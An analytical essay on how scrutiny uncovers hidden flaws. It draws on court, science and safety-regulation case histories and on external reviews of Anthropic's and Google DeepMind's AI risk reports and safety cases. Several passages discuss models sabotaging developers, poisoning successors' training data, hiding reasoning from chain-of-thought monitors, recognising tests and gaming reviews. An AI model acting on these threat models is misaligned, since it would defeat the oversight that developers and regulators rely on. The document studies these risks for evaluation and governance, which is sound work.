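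The other parts of the reform are harder to copy. Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified evaluators, and each one needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning takes a lot of work. Back-checks also deter less when audits are rare. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and each had a 20% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check would be 96%. For an AI evaluator that wrote two reviews a year, the chance would be only 36%. With so few reviews, a regulator could check all of them. Rerunning a safety test would catch an evaluator who misreported the score, but not a model that recognised the test both times and changed its behaviour.

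## Case histories from courts, science and safety regulation

The experiments in earlier sections change one or two features of a review at a time. In real disputes the features all vary at once, and a fact can take years to come out. Five well-documented cases, from a nuclear hearing to a test of rival theories of consciousness, show who held the decisive information and what made it public.

### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

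If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, government researchers in Idaho tested this on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model was too crude to prove that real systems would fail, but nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld them even from the responsible committee in Congress. This account comes from *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, a history from the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory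 Commission.

The AEC hoped to settle the matter quietly by issuing interim safety criteria in June 1971. News of the tests came out anyway, and the AEC called public hearings, which began in January 1972. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees, so it was not a neutral court, but witnesses testified under oath and the critics could question them.

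The critics' technical adviser was Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had no training in nuclear technology. The board spent almost a full day on his qualifications before letting him ask questions, as Walker recounts in *Three Mile Island* (2004). In April 1972, Ford asked Milton Shaw, the head of the AEC's reactor research, which experiments supported an assumption in the agency's accident calculations. Shaw could not recall, and he gave the same answer to many later questions. Shaw had also forbidden researchers on the cooling experiments to discuss their work with the AEC's own regulators.

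The hearings' main revelation was that several members of the regulatory staff, and researchers at the government laboratories in Idaho and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, doubted that the interim criteria gave enough protection. They worried most about the computer programs that predicted how the cooling systems would perform, because few experiments had checked them. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, raised the same concern in a letter to the AEC's chairman two weeks after the hearings began. Most of these experts did not accept the critics' wider case. Questioning also corrected some of the experts' objections. When the industry's lawyers cross-examined the doubters, some admitted errors in their calculations, which made the criteria look better.

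The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had been the first to raise the alarm about a core melting through the floor of its containment building, but it stayed away from the hearings. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, its chairman, Siess (1972), told the AEC that neither members nor staff should take part in person. The committee would give the public only written reports that represented its consensus. Such reports can hide the kind of disagreement that the hearings uncovered among other experts.

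The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal cladding in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. It required designs in which swollen or ruptured fuel could not prevent cooling, and it tightened the requirements for computer predictions. The AEC's staff expected some plants to lose up to 20% of their power output. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the changes cosmetic and wanted output cut by 50% or more, while the industry complained of the cost. But a Westinghouse official told Ford privately that the hearings were having a "good effect" on the company, which redesigned its fuel.

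All this took about three years from the first tests. The hearings alone took up 125 days by Walker's count, or 135 by the NRC's, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Reactors kept running throughout. Opponents who had not taken part in the hearings cited the critical testimony in a petition to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 1975. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Robinson (1975) reasoned that if adverse testimony alone could force a shutdown, an agency could never consider stricter standards without calling its existing ones into question.

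The case fits the laboratory finding that opponents do well when they have a clue to what the other side knows. The critics had heard about the Idaho tests and could make officials answer questions about them. Government researchers, rather than the critics, had discovered the original problem, and the hearings turned the researchers' doubts into public evidence. The critics had to find their own money. In 1974 the Senate voted to give challengers in reactor licensing cases financial and technical help, but House negotiators removed the provision. Clymer and colleagues' proposal to fund risk cases publicly would meet the same need.

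### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave explained in his 2017 speech that poor design and later modifications, beginning in the 1960s, had created a risk that fuel would touch 400-degree pipes in the bottom of the fuselage. The aircraft already had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the defence company BAE Systems drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and that the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

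BAE Systems left the document unfinished, with 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard around the hot pipes carried both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the work properly. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints these findings. The ministry accepted the work with little challenge, and the review complained that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

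In this case the author knew that the analysis was incomplete, and the people who should have checked it did not find out. A hired reviewer could probably have uncovered much of the problem by asking how many hazards were still open. The reviewer would have needed access to the hazard list and a willingness to delay approval, but no special skill in argument. Having the title of independent adviser did not guarantee that QinetiQ had that access or willingness.

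The government announced the review on 4 December 2007, after a military board of inquiry reported on the crash. Haddon-Cave, a barrister specialising in aviation, published his findings almost 23 months later. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his terms of reference, which covered the safety case, maintenance, earlier incidents and responsibility for any failures. He and his team went through 30 years of the aircraft's history. BAE Systems said the cause of the crash would never finally be determined, according to a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

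The review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the qualities the review wanted in these documents, including that they should be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". This kind of risk case is a shorter and more honest safety case, presumably written by the organisation responsible for the system. Clymer and colleagues use the same term for an opponent's argument.

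### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, claiming the implants had made them ill. The two sides' experts disagreed about what the medical research showed, and judges and jurors struggled to tell which experts to believe. Sam Pointer, the federal judge in charge of the combined cases, ordered a neutral panel on 30 May 1996. The Gray Sheet's *Global Breast Implant Settlement Science Panel Will Provide Opinions in Opt-Out Cases* reports that the panel was to advise on the claims of women who had opted out of a general settlement.

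The panel consisted of an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. They met before Pointer for three days in July 1997 to hear and assess the scientific evidence, as reported in Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims* (1997). After two years of work, they announced they had found no consistent evidence that the implants caused disease. They left open the possibility that later studies would find a link, according to California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*.

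Both sides could still call their own experts at trial, but courts could use the panel's reports when deciding which other expert testimony to admit. The panel therefore had a large influence even over cases in which its members would not testify in person, because a court might exclude a weak scientific claim before a jury heard it. The implant maker Dow Corning told Business Insurance that it was "all for" the panel and was confident of the result. A party that expects the evidence to favour it has good reason to welcome a neutral examiner, which might sometimes explain an AI developer's enthusiasm for outside review.

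Plaintiffs' lawyers then alleged that one of the panel's members, Peter Tugwell, had undisclosed contacts with a defendant, Bristol-Myers Squibb. The company replied that the contacts were minimal and concerned arthritis treatments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*. Jurors expect a hired expert to favour the client and can discount the testimony. A neutral expert's authority depends on having no such tie, so an undisclosed contact can do more damage even if it never affected the findings.

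This case involved no known secret that would have settled the question, so it shows how a neutral panel can weigh evidence but not whether one can find what a company has hidden. The case is also unusual because American judges seldom appoint their own experts. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes one other court-appointed panel in the implant litigation, in Oregon.

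### The science court and aspartame

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as a science court, and a presidential advisory group backed the idea in 1976. Experts from opposing sides would argue in public, under a neutral referee, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. These judges would have enough training to follow the argument but no stake in it. They would rule only on disputed facts and leave policy to elected officials.

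Critics called the proposal naive, authoritarian or unnecessary. Political support had faded by 1978, and nobody ever tested the court at full scale. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has since proposed a different version. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she describes scientists questioning each other before a randomly selected jury of citizens, who would then choose one of two policies. Unlike Kantrowitz's judges, who were supposed to keep values out of their decision, Pamuk's jurors would bring their political beliefs with them. Her version would suit a dispute over how much risk from an AI system is acceptable, but Kantrowitz's expert judges seem better qualified to decide whether a test result is valid.

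The closest thing to a real science court was a public board of inquiry on the sweetener aspartame. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspartame for dry foods in July 1974. According to the campaign group IATP, the scientist John Olney and a fellow campaigner named Turner filed an objection, and a study by Olney had found holes in the brains of mice fed aspartic acid, a component of aspartame. In 1975 they agreed to put their concerns to a board of inquiry.

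Before the board could meet, FDA scientists examined records at the manufacturer, G.D. Searle, and concluded that some of its studies were questionable. The agency then suspended the approval and postponed the hearing, according to the FDA's timeline of the case. From 1977, the agency and a group of university pathologists investigated 15 of the studies. The pathologists reviewed 12 and found few if any discrepancies that would significantly change the results, and the FDA reached a similar conclusion about the other three, according to the congressional audit office (GAO). In safety-case terms, the inspectors had raised an undermining defeater, which is a doubt about the evidence, and then largely answered it.

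The board of three university scientists finally met in January 1980 and voted unanimously against approval. In 1981, the FDA's commissioner asked a team of six officials for advice, and the three statisticians among them also thought that Searle had not proved the sweetener safe. One of them called the data on brain tumours in rats "worrisome" in an internal memo, according to UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987). The commissioner approved aspartame anyway that July, seven years after the first approval. His decision, the FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), dealt separately with brain damage and brain tumours, and considered how often untreated rats of the same strain developed such tumours.

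The commissioner's reversal of the board's vote shows how little a careful hearing may achieve if its judges can only advise, though it does not show who was right about aspartame. Checking the records before the hearing was sensible, since a debate over unreliable studies would have wasted everyone's time, but it added more than four years to the wait.

### Rival theories of consciousness

Scientists sometimes handle disputes through adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of opposing theories design a test together. They agree in advance which results would count against each theory, so nobody can later reinterpret a failed prediction as a success. A prominent recent example compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it through a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex,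 at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system integrates information, and its supporters expected the relevant activity to be towards the back of the brain.

Before publishing the results, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published their plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Their co-authors included the leading theorists Stanislas Dehaene, for the workspace theory, and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, for integrated information theory. The theorists worked with a neutral team, and *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* reports that independent laboratories collected the data from separate groups of participants.

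*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported results from 256 people whose brain activity was measured by three methods. Neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed, according to the summary in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. The researchers did not find the burst of prefrontal activity that the workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared, or the sustained synchronisation within the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted.

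A missing signal can mean that the instruments were too weak to detect it. The researchers could rule this out for the workspace prediction because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared. Evaluators need to make a similar check before treating a model's failure in a hacking exercise as strong evidence that the model lacks the skill.

The opponents did not visibly change their minds. The neutral team declined to name a winner and treated the failed predictions as problems for the theories, not as final refutations. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. But the two sides kept cooperating. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further test in monkeys and mice, with Koch and Tononi again as co-authors.

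A developer and a critic could use this method without agreeing about anything else. Before running an evaluation, they would write down which result would defeat the safety claim and what would make the test invalid. A regulator could then act on the result even if neither side conceded. The method works only for disagreements that both sides already know about, so it would not have revealed the Nimrod's unfinished hazard list.

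### What brought the facts out

The table compares the five cases. The times run from different starting points, so they indicate only rough scale.

| Case | Hidden flaw or disputed fact | Who knew | What brought it out | Who decided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling | Emergency water missed a model core, and experts doubted the safety criteria | AEC officials and government researchers | News of the tests, then questioning by critics under oath | The AEC's commissioners | About 3 years from tests to final rule |
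| Nimrod | Fuel could reach hot pipes, and the safety case left this hazard open | BAE Systems knew that the analysis was incomplete | A fatal crash, then a neutral inquiry | The inquiry made findings and the government chose what to adopt | Decades for the flaw, almost 23 months for the review |
| Breast implants | Whether implants caused disease | Nobody knew for certain, and the parties' experts disagreed | A neutral panel's review of the evidence | Trial courts | About 2 years for the panel |
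| Aspartame | Quality of company studies, and possible harm to the brain | Searle held the study records | Objections, FDA inspections, then a public board | The FDA's commissioner | 7 years from first approval to final decision |
| Consciousness | Which theory's predictions would hold | Nobody | A test with criteria agreed in advance | No single judge | Just over 2 years from published plan to results |

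Critics started the process in the reactor and aspartame cases, but they depended on people with access to the evidence. Government researchers had run the cooling tests, and FDA inspectors could examine Searle's records. The critics stopped the agencies from treating the question as settled. An AI regulator might lose that pressure if it relied only on its own investigators, and might never see the developer's records if it relied only on critics.

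The people who uncovered a problem also rarely had the power to act on it. Ford could embarrass an official but not change a temperature limit, and the aspartame board's vote against the sweetener could not keep it off the market. A comparison of procedures that counted only the flaws they found would miss what happened as a result.

### Flaws that leave no record

These histories make scrutiny look more successful than it is. Writers can only describe flaws that somebody eventually found, so the histories leave out cases where every reviewer missed the flaw and no accident followed. The Nimrod's design would probably have attracted little attention if the aircraft had been retired without a fire, even though it would have been just as dangerous.

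Suppose 100 approved systems each have one serious flaw, and a review before release finds 20 of the flaws. Eight of the other 80 systems later have accidents, and an inquiry finds the cause each time. A historian would know of 28 flaws. The review would seem to have caught 20 of the 28, or 71%, when it had caught only 20% of all the flaws. The inquiries would have a perfect record because they began only after a flaw had caused an accident.

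The choice of cases adds another distortion. Long hearings with angry cross-examination produce transcripts, headlines and books, while an investigator who persuades an engineer to fix a fault may leave only one line in a file. Adversarial successes are therefore easier to find than inquisitorial ones of the same value. False alarms are also hard to count. If a reactor runs at reduced power and never has an accident, nobody learns whether the reduction was necessary.

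None of the five disputes went through two procedures under equal conditions, either. A neutral investigator with full access to the AEC's files might have found the same dissent in three months, or might have accepted Shaw's assurances. The planted-flaw tests and laboratory experiments are less realistic, but they include the flaws that everyone missed.

### Inquiries after an accident

Haddon-Cave's success is weak evidence that a similar inquiry would have worked before the crash. By the time he started, it was clear that something had gone badly wrong, and a board of inquiry had already studied the accident. Before an accident, a reviewer who has time to examine thoroughly only ten of the 100 hazards in a safety case, and picks them at random, has a 10% chance of including the one that matters. An investigator looking into a fire in the air already knows to start with the fuel system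 and nearby sources of heat.

Hindsight also makes the open entry for the hot pipes seem damning. In 2004 it was one of many open entries, and a reviewer who demanded answers about all of them would have delayed the project. Colleagues might have seen most of those questions as pedantic.

Motives also change after an accident. Before approval, the author wants to finish, the customer wants the system, and a paid adviser has little to gain from delaying them. After 14 deaths, the public and the families want an explanation, and ministers have strong reasons to provide one. The government could commission a senior lawyer, open decades of records to him and tell him to assign responsibility by name. It could also give him nearly two years, because no launch date depended on his report. A reviewer of an unreleased AI model may get a few weeks and only the documents that the developer selects.

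Regulators can get some of these advantages before anyone dies. The Nimrod inquiry's terms of reference included earlier incidents that might have drawn attention to the risk. An inquiry into a near miss, such as a safeguard that failed without causing harm, would also start with proof that something was wrong and a good idea of where to look. Someone would still have to report the incident and let the investigators see the records.

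## External reviews of AI developers' risk reports

AI developers have begun to let outsiders question their safety arguments without waiting for an accident. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, along with a longer investigation inside the company. Nobody planted flaws in these reports, so a detection rate cannot be calculated from the reviews. They show what a reviewer found with a given amount of access, and how much of those findings the public could read. In 2026, six other reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case with almost no access, which gives a rough comparison.

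### The 2025 sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes, that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. They argued mainly that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable on long tasks to carry out such sabotage, and could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones.

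According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR's team the unredacted report, samples of data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence that Claude Opus 4 was below a company threshold for dangerous autonomy. The review ran from 20 August to late October, and the team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

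METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of the assumptions METR's judgement would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no special tools or settings, unknown to METR, that made the model more capable. METR asked that Anthropic's employees be allowed to read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

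The checklist produced the review's clearest discovery. Several items concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but a model penalised in training for what it writes there may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning instead. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic apparently did not know about this evidence until METR asked a specific question and it had to check, whereas the party with the damaging fact in the laboratory experiment by Block and his colleagues always knew it.

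A deliberate falsehood would have been harder to catch. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers. METR completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and ten interviews would have a 65% chance. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer who tried to game the review.

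An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. The difference is not the number of flaws Anthropic fixed, because some of the final twelve issues were new and Anthropic dealt with others in conversation. The public saw an improved report and a shorter list of issues, and the earlier counts appeared only in a footnote.

Three significant issues remained. First, a model might hide bad goals by habit, without ever writing down a reason to do so. Second, it might recognise tests without writing that down either, which would make good results on those tests less reassuring. Third, METR wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

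One of the minor issues METR raised concerns auditing games, which are described in the section on planted flaws. Anthropic had cited such games as evidence that its auditors could catch a misaligned model. METR replied that the behaviours in those games were broad, common and easy to trigger, so catching them showed little about whether auditors could catch rare or subtle ones.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR had seen both versions and judged that the cuts were small, that the public version marked each one correctly, and that the reasons for them were sound. It recommended summarising one redacted passage, on how much more capable the newer models were than older ones, and Anthropic added some details. Anthropic read METR's review before publication, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes.

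### The internal stress test

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a second review of the same report. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk from Anthropic's side, the team had all the same information, checked every fact, reanalysed many of the results and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion, as METR did. Anthropic (2025) adds that both reviewers, and technical employees more broadly, could read all the redacted text.

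The internal review and METR's review covered the same document with similar access, so comparing them could have shown how much a reviewer's employer affects the findings. However, Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review near the start. This probably helped METR find problems faster, but it also makes the two endorsements weaker evidence than two independent ones. A developer could avoid this by withholding the internal review until the outside reviewer has submitted a first list of issues.

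Anthropic said writing the report and working with both review teams had led it to substantially revise its account of the threats. It also changed its training to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. It did not accept every criticism, but thought more time would have resolved some of the disagreements.

### Weak arguments for an accepted conclusion

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but called several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly doubted the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic tests the model for misbehaviour. METR pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Other misbehaviour might therefore have gone undetected.

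Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached the harshest verdict. It found that the section, which covers the danger that AI could take over research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier finding that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

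METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative one in its summary. In a hypothetical survey of 15 people, one answer would account for almost seven percentage points. The argument also had a larger gap, since it addressed the full automation of research but overlooked the possibility that AI could dramatically speed up research before then. By the autumn, that possibility had become the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic.

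METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR's review undermined the report's argument without refuting its claim, as undercutting defeaters often do.

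Both spring reviews relied on experience from after the model's release. In March, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to finish before release has no such experience. In May, a pre-release deadline would have left METR with its own tests and an argument it considered inadequate.

Anthropic prepared revisions in both cases. METR reviewed the revised versions too, but it published both sets of reviews and recommended reading the original set. This is better than the October 2025 practice because readers can see what was wrong with a report even after the developer has fixed it.

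### Silent exits and the right to redact

In February and March 2026, METR carried out a joint assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that no company had the right to approve.

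A company could also leave at any time before it approved the disclosures, and METR would not tell anyone. This protected any company with something to hide, since outsiders would not know to ask why it had left. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details. METR mentioned a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, and it said that some interesting supporting details had been left out without mention.

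METR acknowledged that it set these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected both its offer of a silent exit and its decisions about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards. One commenter on the announcement thought these admissions might be the most important part of the report, since they suggest that METR needs the companies more than they need METR.

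Later agreements gave Anthropic different kinds of control over what reviewers wrote. For a test of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They described it as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report.

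### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, five days before that light review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the METR team had six people, who received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto the publication of the team's risk analysis.

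The first detailed public example of such close access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. The table compares the terms of this assessment with those of three other METR publications on Anthropic.

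| Publication | What METR could examine | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 (METR) | Unredacted report, test data, answers to questions, one interview | Review before publication | No changes by Anthropic |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (METR) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days with the model | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
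| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | The internal risk report | Veto or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes by METR |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 (METR) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the misalignment review, over which it had the greatest formal power, but redacted a great deal from the acceleration assessment, over which it had less. This is probably because eleven weeks inside the company gave the acceleration assessment many more secrets to reveal than a light review of a single document. Giving reviewers more access may therefore mean that the public sees a smaller share of the reasons for their verdict.

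METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least see where the gaps are, which they could not always do with the joint report.

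The remaining public evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9. Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable analyses of the index gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. An outsider could conclude from these numbers that progress had hardly accelerated.

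METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't check METR's interpretation without seeing that evidence, so they have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

### The early warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible.

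METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was not false, but it presented an uncertain estimate close to two as a statement that the company was below two. Readers who had only the public version could not have discovered this.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company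 had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It accepted the warning, but not that the summer's models had triggered it. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things.

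### Google DeepMind's safety case from outside

Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need two abilities to do so: stealth equal to that of the best humans, and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of itself and its circumstances. Tests on simplified tasks suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

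The six reviewers behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. METR's acceleration assessment took about six person-months, so the two teams differed more in access than in effort. DeepMind clarified the intention behind the main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise relied on published documents.

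The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind's safety case claimed. It did not define severe harm, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether DeepMind had used the case in any decision about releasing Gemini.

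They also looked for counter-examples to the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both accidents involved only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, without covert behaviour.

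The first example is strong evidence against DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The second falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion definition. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that a model that deliberately passes off a destructive update as routine is using stealth. The examples would still matter if this deception takes much less skill than the tests assumed. According to the reviewers, DeepMind supported its premise only with an intuitive comparison to human employees, although it had labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples".

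The reviewers also objected that the safety case might not hold over time. It relied partly on the model lacking situational awareness, an ability DeepMind was working to increase because it makes AI products more useful. They wanted the case to specify what future behaviour would invalidate it.

After listing defeaters step by step, the team brainstormed other plausible arguments and developed the three most promising into structured counter-cases. A counter-case gives a developer more to answer than a list of doubts does, because its writers have to explain how its parts together imply that the system is unsafe. Two members also tried weighing the evidence with formal measures of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They found that this made them look at the evidence from different angles, but the resulting numbers were not directly useful.

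The reviewers had no ties to DeepMind, but they were not neutral about method, since one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the assurance framework they applied. Some of their objections are about missing elements that this framework requires, and someone would still have to decide which of those omissions make the system more dangerous.

### What access changed

The two groups read different documents from different companies, so access may not explain all the differences in their findings. The table lists some of the flaws and what the reviewers seem to have needed to find them.

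| Flaw | Found by | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training may have put pressure on the model's written reasoning | METR, 2025 | A question that Anthropic agreed to investigate |
| A missing survey answer counted as a negative | METR, May 2026 | Presumably, the individual answers |
| Public wording hid how close an estimate was to two | METR, November 2026 | The private and public reports |
| A model might have strategic reasons to hide its abilities | METR, 2025 | The published report |
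| "Severe harm" and "internal deployment" lacked clear meanings | DeepMind's outside reviewers | The published case |
| Ordinary accidents had already caused severe harm | DeepMind's outside reviewers | The published case and public history |

Access beyond the public report mattered more for finding false or misleading statements of fact than for finding faults in reasoning. About nine of the twelve issues in METR's 2025 review concern arguments that a careful reader of the public report could also have criticised. But that count understates the value of access, because Anthropic had already corrected some of the problems METR's questions brought up.

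The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no inside access, so they often could not tell whether something was missing from the safety work or only from the paper. For example, they asked for a hazard analysis and a system description, but noted that DeepMind might have had both without publishing them. An insider could settle such a question in one conversation. Some of the reviewers' objections may therefore be false alarms, which a developer could prevent by publishing more.

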